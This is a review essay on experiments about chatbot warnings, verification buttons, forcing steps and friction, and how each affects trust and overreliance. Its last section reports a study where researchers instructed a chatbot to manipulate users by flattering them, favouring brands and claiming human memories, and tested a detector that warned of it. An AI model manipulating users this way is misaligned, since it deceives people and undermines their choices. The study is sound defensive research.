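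Self-selection can also hide an effect. Suppose the people who click are careful users who like the chatbot and would have rated it 5.5 without checking. If checking lowers their rating to 5.0, it matches the non-clickers' rating. The two groups would then show no difference, even though checking lowered trust by the same half-point as before.

The effect of assignment avoids both problems because it compares everyone who got the button with everyone who didn't. In the table, that difference is 0.15, from 4.70 to 4.55. This number is more useful to a company deciding whether to add the button, since everyone would get it, including people who ignore it. A researcher who wants to know whether the check itself works would use the 0.5 instead.

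Aida was new to everyone, and participants rated her after the chat, so the experiment couldn't show whether any individual's trust changed. When McVerry writes that trust "decreased", he must mean that one group's ratings were lower than another's. The researchers could have asked for a rating just before the button appeared, to see whether those who later clicked it were already more doubtful. But the question might have made people suspicious and changed how many of them clicked.

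### From the whole group back to the clickers

Researchers can often calculate the effect of clicking from the effect of assignment, even though they don't know what the clickers would have said without the button. In the example, the whole group's average falls by 0.15, and only 30% clicked. If the clickers account for the entire fall, their average must have fallen by 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.5, which is the true effect.

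The same reasoning can show how sceptical the clickers were to begin with. Non-clickers gave 5.0, and the group without the button averaged 4.70. About 70% of that group must also be people who would never have clicked, so the other 30% must have averaged 4.0. Liao and Sundar's experiment allows a similar comparison between people who skipped the optional check and people who never had one. If the skippers trusted Aida more, the clickers were probably more sceptical from the start. Equal ratings would make self-selection less of a worry.

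Both calculations assume that the button has no effect on people who don't click it, an assumption statisticians call the *exclusion restriction*. It is reasonable for many medical trials, since a pill does nothing for people who don't take it. It is in dispute for optional checks, though, because seeing the button may raise or lower people's trust even if they don't click it. The next table uses the same example and changes only the button's effect on people who don't click it.

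| Illustrative effect of an unclicked button | Whole group with the button | Fall from 4.70 | Fall divided by 30% uptake | True effect of clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.55 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Raises trust by 0.1 | 4.62 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Lowers trust by 0.1 | 4.48 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Raises trust by 0.3 | 4.76 | −0.06 | −0.20 | 0.50 |

If the button's presence raises non-clickers' trust by a tenth of a point, the estimated effect of the check shrinks by almost half. If it raises their trust by three tenths, the check seems to raise trust, although it lowers the trust of everyone who uses it. The estimate is this sensitive when uptake is low because there are many non-clickers, and dividing by the uptake rate magnifies the button's effect on them. At the 50% uptake in Liao and Sundar's experiment, the same tenth of a point would change the estimate by only 0.1.

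Век and McVerry disagree about which cue participants in that condition saw, and this affects what the result shows. If participants saw a button that didn't work, as Век reports, the condition is close to a direct test of the assumption. People who saw a check they couldn't use trusted Aida about as much as people who saw none, which suggests that an unclicked button neither helps nor harms. Even then, pressing a button that doesn't work is a different experience from ignoring one that does. If participants saw a warning icon, as McVerry reports, their ratings measure the effect of a warning, and the effect of an unclicked button remains open.

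Dividing by uptake also magnifies the margin of error. With 120 people in each group and the same guess of 1.3 points for the spread of ratings, the fall of 0.15 has a margin of about 0.33 either way. Dividing both by 0.30 gives an estimated fall of 0.5 with a margin of 1.1, so anything from a rise of 0.6 to a fall of 1.6 would fit the data. Researchers would need almost 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.15. A small experiment can therefore easily miss the benefit of an optional check to the few people who use it.

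### The required check gives a cleaner comparison

Participants in the required condition did not choose whether to click, so comparing all of them with everyone who had no check shows the check's effect without self-selection. This is the main advantage of testing both kinds of check in one experiment. The comparison could still be biased if impatient people quit the study when they reached the required step, because those who stayed would be more patient than the group without a check.

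In their abstract, Liao and Sundar attribute the fall in credibility to "acting on the verification affordance", which could cover both people who had to click and people who chose to. Combining the two groups in an analysis brings back some of the self-selection. In the invented example, suppose that 120 people get each design and that a required check lowers everyone's trust by 0.5, to an average of 4.20. Adding the 36 people who clicked the optional check, whose trust averages 3.5, lowers the combined average to 4.04. That is 0.66 below the group without a check, so the analysis overstates the effect by about a third. In the real experiment, voluntary clickers would make up roughly a third of the combined group.

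Comparing the two checks can also show whether a required check helps the people who would otherwise have skipped it. In the example, the optional check lowers the whole group's trust by 0.15. If a required check also lowers it by only 0.15, the reluctant users have clicked through without learning anything, and requiring the check has annoyed them for no benefit. If it lowers trust by 0.40, the extra 0.25 comes from the 70% who would have skipped the check, whose trust falls by about 0.36 on average. This calculation again assumes that an unclicked button has no effect and that willing users react the same way when the check is required.

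The reported pattern favours the required check over the optional one for this task, whatever the exact effect sizes. Half of the people with an optional check never saw the evidence against Aida's claims. Concluding that a required check works better depends on the reasonable assumption that at least some reluctant users take in what they see. The passive cue could have worked better only if it had a sizeable effect that the experiment missed, which is unlikely because the trust ratings were similar.

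### A check that always found an error

The check in this experiment was unusually good because participants could reach it with a click and it dealt with the claim in front of them. In everyday use, a person may have to think of a search, choose among the results and decide which one to believe. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of how people use web search and chatbots, participants who checked more extensively were no more likely to reach the correct answer, particularly on difficult tasks. On two of the tasks, many of them failed to reach the answer supported by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and more checking did not improve their results.

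This doesn't contradict Liao and Sundar, because they tested a button that led straight to the evidence. Their result is probably close to the most a check can achieve. A button that only opened a search engine would leave users to do most of the checking themselves, and some would end up more convinced of the false claim.

Participants also saw only false information, so the experiment doesn't show how the check would have affected their trust in true answers. If Aida had correctly said that chemotherapy can treat some cancers and the check had confirmed it, people might have trusted Aida more. Or having to verify the answer might have suggested that there was a reason to doubt it, and people might have believed it less despite the confirmation. The experiment also can't separate people who learned that a claim was false from people who became suspicious because the researchers had asked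 them to check.

Outside the laboratory, most checks would confirm the answer. If each check that exposed an error lowered trust by 0.5 points, and each check that confirmed an answer raised it by 0.1, someone who checked ten answers and found nine of them right would end up 0.4 points more trusting. That might be reasonable for a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten, but participants trusted Aida less after checking its claims.

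The result for conversational style has the same gap. If a friendly manner raises belief in true and false answers equally, a plainer chatbot would make people more suspicious of all health advice without helping them tell true from false. Liao and Sundar could test this by giving half of each group true claims and the other half false ones, much as researchers have done with forced and optional fact-checks of news headlines. They would need at least twice as many participants to keep the same precision for the false claims.

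## Experiments on passive warnings

Liao and Sundar's warning icon left trust in Aida almost unchanged, but that result may not apply to ChatGPT, which displays a written warning and answers questions about much more than health. Six other experiments tested written warnings, on subjects from sunscreen to European elections. They variously measured trust, whether people intended to check answers, whether they chose to check them, and how they used doubtful advice. Most got a *null result*, meaning no detectable effect, though some, like the icon experiment, could have missed a small effect.

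### Trust in the chatbot and its answers

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues asked 508 adults in Germany to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone then read a finished conversation between a user and a chatbot called ChatAI. Half first saw a disclaimer about ChatAI's unknown data sources and possible quality problems.

Participants who got the disclaimer rated ChatAI's trustworthiness about 0.14 standard deviations lower and the credibility of its information about 0.12 lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance. They also rated the chatbot about 0.2 standard deviations less objective. That difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had decided in advance to disregard any effect smaller than 0.3, so they rejected their hypothesis about objectivity too.

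Greussing and colleagues conclude in their discussion that the disclaimer did not affect these perceptions at all, which is slightly stronger than their results support. All three ratings fell, but the effect was very small. The largest fall was in perceived objectivity, the belief that a passive warning should weaken according to the HAII-TIME model. People's existing attitudes towards chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the disclaimer did.

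In the same team's second experiment, with 1,059 people, participants saw the source of a conversation as more objective when the text appeared gradually, with typing indicators, than when it appeared all at once. This increase was roughly twice as large as the decrease from the disclaimer. A chatbot with both a warning and an animated chat window could therefore seem more objective than one with neither.

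ChatAI's information was correct, so a large fall in trust would have been harmful. The experiment suggests that a disclaimer does little to reduce belief in correct answers, but it can't show whether a disclaimer protects people from wrong ones.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) used misleading material in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. In their first experiment, 603 American adults took part in six groups of about 100. Most groups read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article, and the researchers edited it for clarity. One group then saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

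Before reading the article, another group read a 174-word explanation that AI tools learn from human data and can reproduce human biases, can't tell accurate information from inaccurate, and sometimes produce false claims. Psychologists call this kind of advance warning *inoculation* because it is meant to prepare people to resist a misleading message.

The explanation lowered general trust in AI-generated information by about 0.43 standard deviations, compared with the article alone. The bare-disclaimer group's trust differed from the article-only group's by about 0.23 standard deviations, which is within the margin of error of 0.28. Spearing and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favoured "no effect" by only 1.6 to 1, so the disclaimer may still have changed trust a little.

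The explanation gave reasons, but it was also about 25 times as long as the disclaimer and came before the article instead of after it. Any of these differences could account for the result, so it doesn't show that people need reasons and not just a warning. A group that read the explanation after the article, or the seven-word disclaimer before it, would have helped to separate these effects.

A warning can also lower trust in different people for different reasons. Spearing and colleagues cite an earlier American experiment on news stories with a disclaimer about misleading, AI-generated content. Among Democrats, the disclaimer reduced the credibility of a story that suited their politics but not of one that didn't. Among Republicans, it reduced the credibility only of the story that didn't suit their politics, a difference that an average over both parties would hide.

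Todkar (2026) claims in *The Transparency Trap* that disclaimers can increase trust because people read them as a sign of honesty. The study collected 378 ratings from 52 people, who each read roughly ten short paragraphs on finance, medicine or AI. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, a disclaimer in small or bold type at the end, or a disclaimer in a banner at the top. The disclaimer on the AI paragraphs read, "This is general information about AI systems and may be inaccurate or incomplete."

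Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.23 for small type, 3.40 for bold type and 3.26 for the banner, and placement had no statistically significant effect on the ratings. However, people who had seen no disclaimer also gave an average rating of 3.12, so it's unclear what the question measured in the other groups.

The evidence for the honesty effect comes from open-ended comments. One participant, for example, said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. A few comments can't show that disclaimers raise trust on average, though this reaction is plausible and fits the idea that a safety feature can reassure people who don't use it. Todkar also takes the AI banner's low influence rating as evidence that people overlook familiar warnings, but the banner's score of 3.11 was only 0.01 below the score for no disclaimer.

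Todkar's results may also not apply to the people who most need a warning, because most participants had a master's degree and most were men. Such participants may know more than average about AI errors and so learn less from a warning, and they may be quicker to see a disclaimer as a sign of good practice.

### Intention to check among older adults in China

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, got the clearest positive result of the six. They recruited 200 people aged 60 or over in mainland China, through community centres, clinic waiting areas and groups on the messaging app WeChat. Participants saw screenshots of two AI answers, one about a travel or service decision and one about poor sleep and tiredness.

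Half of the participants saw only the answers. The other half saw the same answers with a row of source tags and a short panel underneath. The tags had generic names such as "authoritative source A". The panel warned that the answer might be incomplete or might not suit the reader's circumstances, and recommended authoritative sources and, where appropriate, professional advice. The panel is a passive warning. The tags look like an optional check, but participants saw them in a screenshot and could not open them, so they could work only as a cue.

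After each answer, participants said how likely they were to check it. They also saw a small line marked "source information (expandable)", which they could click to open. Yu and colleagues used these clicks as a behavioural proxy for checking.

| Outcome | Answer only | With warning and source tags | Adjusted effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to check, 1 to 7 | 4.41 | 4.72 | +0.29 (0.13 to 0.46) |
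| Opened the source information | 27% | 42% | Odds 1.76 times as high (0.95 to 3.27) |
| Intention to rely on the answer, 1 to 7 | 5.03 | 4.97 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.03) |
| Perceived trustworthiness, 1 to 7 | 5.39 | 5.20 | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.02) |

Intention to check rose by half a standard deviation. The estimated effect on clicking was about 0.3 standard deviations, with a range from just below zero to 0.65, so it could have been as large as the effect on intention. The estimate for clicking is much less precise because it relies on a single yes-or-no action from each of 200 people, while intention was measured as an average of six ratings.

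The raw gap of 15 percentage points in clicking would be narrowly significant by the usual test, but it is not significant after the researchers adjust for differences between the groups. By chance, 30% of the people who saw the additions had a college education, compared with 14% of the others, and better-educated people may be more likely to open source information with or without the additions.

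A bigger problem is what the two measures record. To measure intention, the researchers asked participants whether they would cross-check the answer, look to authoritative sources and consult professionals. This was almost exactly the advice in the warning panel participants had just seen. Some may have repeated it because it was fresh in their minds or because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it.

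The click measure has a similar weakness. The screenshots with source tags included a note that source information could be expanded, but participants who saw them could not expand it. When an expandable line with a similar label appeared below the questions, some may have opened it just to see what was there. The line opened a brief, neutral panel that contained little information. Yu and colleagues call the click a sign of curiosity about sources, not evidence of real checking.

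Screenshots also remove much of what makes checking hard. Participants had no task of their own to finish, and they saw only two answers, so they had little chance to get used to the warning. Because the warning and the tags always appeared together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. They may even have worked against each other, with the warning encouraging people to check and the words "authoritative source" suggesting that they didn't need to.

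A third of the participants had help from a relative or an interviewer, who read the screen aloud if necessary. Among the 134 people who completed the survey alone, average intention to check was 4.70 with the additions and 4.50 without, and the adjusted difference could have been zero. The published averages imply a much larger gap among those who had help, about 4.76 with the additions and 4.22 without. That group had only 66 people, so the larger gap may be due to chance, but the help could plausibly explain it. People are more likely to notice a warning that is read aloud, and they may also answer more cautiously when somebody is sitting beside them.

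The AI answers were cautious and contained no deliberate errors. The small fall in perceived trustworthiness therefore applied to reasonable answers, and the higher intention to check can't show that anyone would have caught a wrong one.

### Choosing which political answers to verify

In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) studied the choice to verify an answer, with 1,417 participants in Germany. They used a preregistered *conjoint experiment*, which randomly varies several features of an item at once to estimate how much each one affects people's choices. The items were AI answers to search queries about the 2024 European elections. The answers varied in disclaimers, cited sources, accuracy and topic, with 108 possible combinations.

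Neither the disclaimers nor the cited sources made participants significantly more likely to choose verification. The accuracy and topic of the answer did affect that choice, and participants were also more likely to verify an answer they already doubted. The abstract gives no effect sizes, but with this many participants the experiment is unlikely to have missed a large effect of the disclaimer.

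The disclaimer had no detectable added effect, even though the content changed participants' choices in the same experiment. This makes the finding more informative than another null result on trust. If nothing had changed their choices, participants might have been clicking at random, or the task might have been too artificial.

In a review of the field in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found no studies that varied the subject of an answer to see whether people scrutinise some subjects more than others. The result from Knor and colleagues also partly fills this gap, though they varied the topic only within electoral politics. Voters may well be more careful about some election questions than others, but we can infer little from this about whether people scrutinise answers on politics more than answers on medicine or benefit rates.

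Participants were less likely to choose to verify answers that cited highly credible sources, whether or not they personally trusted those sources. Knor and colleagues conclude that verification cues may unintentionally make people less critical. Their evidence for this comes from the cited sources. The disclaimers seem not to have affected which answers participants chose to verify, so this conclusion is not a reason for a company to drop its disclaimer.

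People can reasonably check an answer less when it cites a good source, as long as the source supports the answer. But citations can raise trust even when they are irrelevant, as in the experiment that Cho and Lim cite. The American experiment *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) also found that links and citations raised trust in AI search results.

The link between doubt and verification may not be causal. Knor and colleagues did not assign doubt at random, and people who doubted an answer may have known more about the election. Choosing to verify an answer in a survey takes less effort than finding and reading a reliable page, so a warning that doesn't change that choice seems unlikely to do better when checking takes five minutes.

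### Use of misleading and disputed advice

Spearing and colleagues measured participants' beliefs as well as their trust. After reading their article and doing a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics, such as that lower taxes for companies and high earners would ultimately benefit all of society. The difference in agreement between people who had read the misleading article and people who had read an unrelated one about a radio host shows how much the misleading article influenced its readers.

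A second experiment, with 620 people, used a new article with invented experts and statistics. It dropped the bare disclaimer and added a 77-word correction after the article. The correction said fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The figures in the table are converted from the published test statistics, with margins of error just under ±0.3.

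| What came with the ChatGPT article | Influence of the article, experiment 1 | Influence of the article, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 standard deviations | 0.85 standard deviations |
| Bare disclaimer afterwards | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Explanation beforehand | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Correction afterwards | Not tested | 0.48 |
| Explanation beforehand and correction afterwards | Not tested | 0.20 |

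The disclaimer hardly reduced the article's influence. The Bayes factor favoured "no effect" by almost 6 to 1, much stronger evidence of no effect than there was for trust, although the margin of error does not rule out a moderate benefit. The longer explanation did no better in the first experiment, even though it clearly lowered trust in AI. In the second, it may have helped slightly, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

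People can come to trust AI less and still absorb what it tells them. Spearing and colleagues suggest that their participants became more sceptical but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. The correction gave participants an alternative to the article's claims, and it reduced the article's influence. Only the explanation and the correction together reduced that influence to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

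These results may not carry over directly to questions with a factual answer. Whether tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone is partly a matter of political opinion, and a reader who agrees with the article hasn't made the same kind of mistake as someone who copies an outdated benefit rate. The task also didn't include a way to check anything. It could test whether "ChatGPT can make mistakes" lowered belief, but it was a poor test of "Check important info", because few people would stop to check information halfway through a paid ten-minute survey.

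Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested how the same wording affects decisions. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT said the other was correct and explained why. The student could then change their answer. Half of the students saw a prominent warning with the feedback.

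Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). Given the 15.3% baseline, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 8% to 32% with the warning, so the trial was too small to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the number of changes. The title's claim that such warnings "fail" is stronger than these results support.

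Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case in this trial to fit both diagnoses, so the chatbot's advice wasn't clearly wrong. Students didn't necessarily make an error by switching diagnoses or avoid one by refusing to switch. The trial therefore measures how much weight students gave to a chatbot that disagreed with them, but it can't measure overreliance, which is narrower.

The warning may have made students more willing to argue with the chatbot without changing what they decided. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those given the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those without it. The difference just missed statistical significance.

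Kıyak and colleagues think the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that the warning couldn't lower it much further, which they call a behavioural floor. They compare the students' average weight of 0.15 with the average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice-taking. But the two figures are hard to compare, because the earlier studies often ask for a numerical estimate, which people can shift part of the way towards the advice. A student choosing between two diagnoses can only switch or stay.

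In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading AI explanations made diagnoses significantly less accurate. Kıyak and colleagues' students had several years of training and had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Perhaps their experience or early commitment produced the low figure in that study. In either case, the floor effect would be specific to that group and task, and a warning might still help beginners.

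### Unnoticed, already known or too general

Greussing and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on whether people overlooked the warning. Their survey asked participants whether they remembered being told about ChatAI's data sources, and 55% failed this check. When the researchers excluded them, the disclaimer still had no significant effect, so inattention probably doesn't explain the whole null result. But only about 230 people remained, too few to detect an effect smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. People who remember a disclaimer may also differ from those who forget it.

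Yu and colleagues also checked whether participants noticed the additions. When these were on the screen, 75% of participants reported seeing a source prompt, as did 15% of those shown none. Most people evidently noticed something, and this experiment also had the clearest effect, so noticing may well be necessary. But the sunscreen study suggests that it isn't enough. Kıyak and colleagues' prominent warning would have been hard to miss, and it had no detectable effect either.

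Perhaps people already knew that AI makes mistakes. That could explain the floor in the medical trial, but the low rate of switching there could equally come from participants' confidence in their own diagnoses. Spearing and colleagues' experiments are more useful here because their longer explanation lowered trust in AI, which shows that trust had room to fall. The article also influenced people about as much when it was attributed to ChatGPT as when it was attributed to an unknown human writer, so whatever these readers knew about AI errors, they weren't applying it to the text.

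A warning might still work better on people who know little about chatbots. Greussing and colleagues looked for such differences and reported no significant ones. But a warning most clearly raised the intention to check among the older adults in Yu and colleagues' survey, 60% of whom had never used an AI chatbot. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The evidence best fits the explanation that warnings are too general. A line that appears under every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, whereas in Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, a correction about one particular article reduced that article's influence. But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of specificity, because the correction also supplied counterarguments and the bare disclaimer wasn't tested alongside it. The correction's effect was also not reliably larger than that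 of the general explanation. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare a general and a specific warning of the same length, in the same place, and ask people what they had noticed and how often they had thought the chatbot was wrong before seeing the warning.

Blanchard and colleagues reach a similar view in their review of a wider set of studies. They find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions, although only three of the 18 studies they list tested a general warning or disclaimer. They see more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail. In one of the studies, doing this helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately across three tasks.

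Such a description is still a passive warning, and a company can write one without knowing which individual answers are wrong. The letter-writer might read, for example, that the chatbot often gives out-of-date figures for benefits. She would then have a reason to doubt the answer of £8.86 more than most, though she would not know it was wrong.

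## Experiments on required steps

The letter-writer can ignore a warning that the chatbot often gives out-of-date benefit figures, but she can't skip a step that locks the copy button until she completes it. How much the step helps depends on what it makes her do. Researchers have tested many required steps, but most don't count as checks because the user never looks at any evidence about the answer.

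### What each step could reveal

| Required step | What the letter-writer does | How it could expose the error in £8.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Writes down her own figure before she sees the chatbot's | She half-remembers a higher rate and notices the mismatch |
| Waiting | Sits through a delay before the answer appears | She uses the time to think, and knows something relevant |
| Explaining or criticising | Writes what the answer assumes, or why it might be wrong | She realises the figure could be old, but still has to look up the new one |
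| Checking evidence | Opens the page of official rates | The page shows £9.95 |
| Clicking to continue | Presses a button marked "I understand" | It can't, unless the button comes with new information |

Checking evidence is the only required step that gives users facts they didn't already have. Answering first, waiting and explaining can expose an error if users have the relevant knowledge or can see the evidence, as when a doctor disagrees with an AI about an X-ray. These three steps are much less promising for people who asked a chatbot because they didn't know the answer.

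A required click that shows no new information takes time and doesn't help users identify which answers are wrong. It can still change behaviour, as the full-page web warnings did when they made people turn back. The forced button in Liao and Sundar's experiment was different because it opened the evidence.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing functions into research on AI advice. The idea came from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors reconsider quick judgments. Buçinca and her co-authors suspected that people form a general impression of how good the AI is instead of weighing each suggestion separately. If so, an explanation beside a suggestion may only make the AI look more competent.

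Participants saw photographs of meals. In each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten options. A simulated AI made suggestions, and it identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrate.

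Some participants had no AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, and one version also showed a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. Of the three forcing designs, one made participants answer first and then let them revise, one made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one hid the suggestion behind a button. The analysis covered 199 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each tried two designs.

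| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Overreliance on the choice of ingredient fell by 16 percentage points. But people with no AI still did far better on these meals, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. For the whole replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

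Extra thought was enough to catch the AI's error because the photograph was on the screen throughout, and a participant who looked at it properly could see the rice or bread that the AI had missed. The letter-writer has no such evidence in front of her, so she could not learn the current rate by looking at £8.86 for thirty seconds.

The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, but fewer than 50 people on average saw each one, so the experiment was too small to rank them. The hidden suggestion may also have worked because participants could answer without pressing the button, and so avoid the wrong suggestion without having to judge it.

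### Who disliked the steps, and who gained

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the designs that showed suggestions immediately. Trust fell from 3.91 to 3.72 and willingness to use the system often fell from 3.78 to 3.62, but neither fall was statistically significant. Participants did not find the task more difficult.

Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Their main evidence is that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation could appear even if the designs all had the same effect, because someone inclined to trust an AI will probably rate it highly and follow its mistakes.

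The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the middle score.

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | Fell from 77% to 57% | Fell from 50% to 37% |
| Picked the right ingredient | Rose from 8% to 29% | Rose from 9% to 26% |
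| Got the whole replacement right | Rose from 2% to 11% | Rose from 3% to about 6% |

Both halves got better at picking the ingredient. Only the people who enjoy thinking improved significantly on the whole replacement, and only they became significantly less likely to follow the wrong choice. But a significant result in only one half doesn't prove that the halves differ, and the gaps between them are modest. Trust and liking also fell significantly only among the people who enjoy thinking. The others rated both types of design about equally, so dropping a forcing step because people who enjoy thinking complain may take it away from people who didn't mind it.

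In a later experiment, 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from those recommendations (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026, *AI Watchdog*). The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition, which is consistent with the earlier finding about who benefits.

### Questioning an AI's plan

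People who use AI to write may have to judge several pages rather than make a single decision, such as picking an ingredient. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps on this kind of work with 214 participants in the UK and the US. Each participant reviewed five AI-written documents, such as a news summary and a set of meeting minutes, along with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps) that carried over into the document.

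Before giving their final verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer. Another group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and the control group only clicked "Proceed".

The assumptions group accepted flawed documents least often, and the what-if group most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who only clicked. Doing both exercises was no better than doing one. The assumptions group also rejected sound documents least often, though that could be chance. There is therefore no sign that the exercise made people suspicious of everything.

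The comparison with the control group may understate the effect of a forcing step. Before the step appeared, everyone had to rate how ready the document was, including the control group, who then only clicked. The control group had therefore already stopped to form a judgment, which many users of a real chatbot never do.

The two exercises plausibly help users find different problems. A user has to compare a plan with the task to state what the plan assumes. One participant in a separate set of 12 interviews didn't know where to start checking, but noticed while stating the plan's assumptions that the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have. Users can imagine a step failing without asking whether it belonged in the plan.

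As in the meal experiment, users' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. Participants rated the combined exercise as the most helpful, yet it did not reliably reduce their errors. The two experiments differ on mental effort. Here, the assumptions exercise had the lowest overreliance and the lowest rating for mental effort, which was significantly lower than the rating for the combined exercise. Overall workload was similar in all four groups.

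It is less clear whether they agree that forcing steps reduce overreliance. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, gave the assumptions group less than half the control group's odds of judging a document correctly (odds ratio 0.45). Ghosh and colleagues present this as consistent with their simpler comparison, but it shows the opposite effect. The second analysis also reverses the results for the two types of document, with participants more accurate on flawed documents than on sound ones. Wrong judgments may have been coded as right ones in the model. If so, the exercise roughly doubled the odds of a correct judgment. If not, it reduced them. Until this is resolved, the experiment only weakly supports the earlier finding.

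### Making the AI harder to reach

A step can also come before the answer, to discourage people from asking for it. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tested this with 100 Americans, who answered multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. They could press a button to see an AI's answer.

Participants first took a quiz with five questions on each topic. In the friction group, anyone who beat the AI's usual score on a topic saw a second button whenever they asked for help with that topic. A message with the button asked whether they really wanted to see the AI's prediction and compared the AI's expected score with their own.

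| Topic | AI's accuracy | People who met the second button | Participants' accuracy without and with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | 30% | 42 of 53 | 40% and 46% |
| Mathematics | About 30% | 49 of 53 | 67% and 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 of 53 | 55% and 58% |
| Biology | About 90% | None | 67% and 67% |

The friction group asked for the AI's answers significantly less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. Asking less often was sensible in foreign policy and mathematics, where the AI was usually wrong. But requests also fell in biology, where the second button never appeared and the AI was right far more often than the participants. This is a *spillover*, an effect on cases the designer meant to leave alone.

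Collins and colleagues suggest that people who learned the AI was weak at mathematics assumed it was weak at biology too, or that praise for their own ability made people more confident in general. In biology, the friction group's estimate of the AI's score was lower than the other group's (55% against 60%), and their estimate of their own score was higher (48% against 40%). These differences are small for groups of this size, and both groups greatly underestimated the AI.

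The extra click and the message always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. One participant called the message "a major factor" because it gave her a reason to rely on herself. The extra click alone might have had less effect, and perhaps less spillover.

The quiz was also a crude way to decide who needed friction. Someone guessing at random among four options would get at least two of five questions right about 37% of the time. That beats an AI that scored 30%, so the system would tell some people who knew nothing about a topic that they were better at it than the AI. The AI was an early OpenAI model that the researchers had made worse on two topics. Few users could beat a current model on questions like these, so a rule based on expertise would now rarely apply.

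### A warning that demands a reply

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a warning people could dismiss with the same warning plus a required reply, so their study isolates the effect of the requirement better than most do. The 150 American participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to manipulate them at ten points in the conversation, for example by flattering them, favouring a brand or claiming human memories. After most of these turns, participants chose whether to accept the chatbot's suggestion.

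AI Watchdog is an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate AI model detects manipulation. It also shows a prompt with the suspected tactic and a question about the exchange. Some participants could close the prompt, while others had to type a reply before they could continue, although the system accepted any text. Two more groups got no warnings during the chat but read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

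| Group (30 people each) | Followed the manipulative suggestion | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No AI Watchdog | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and written example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning with a required reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance significantly. In one choice, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people without AI Watchdog chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable warning.

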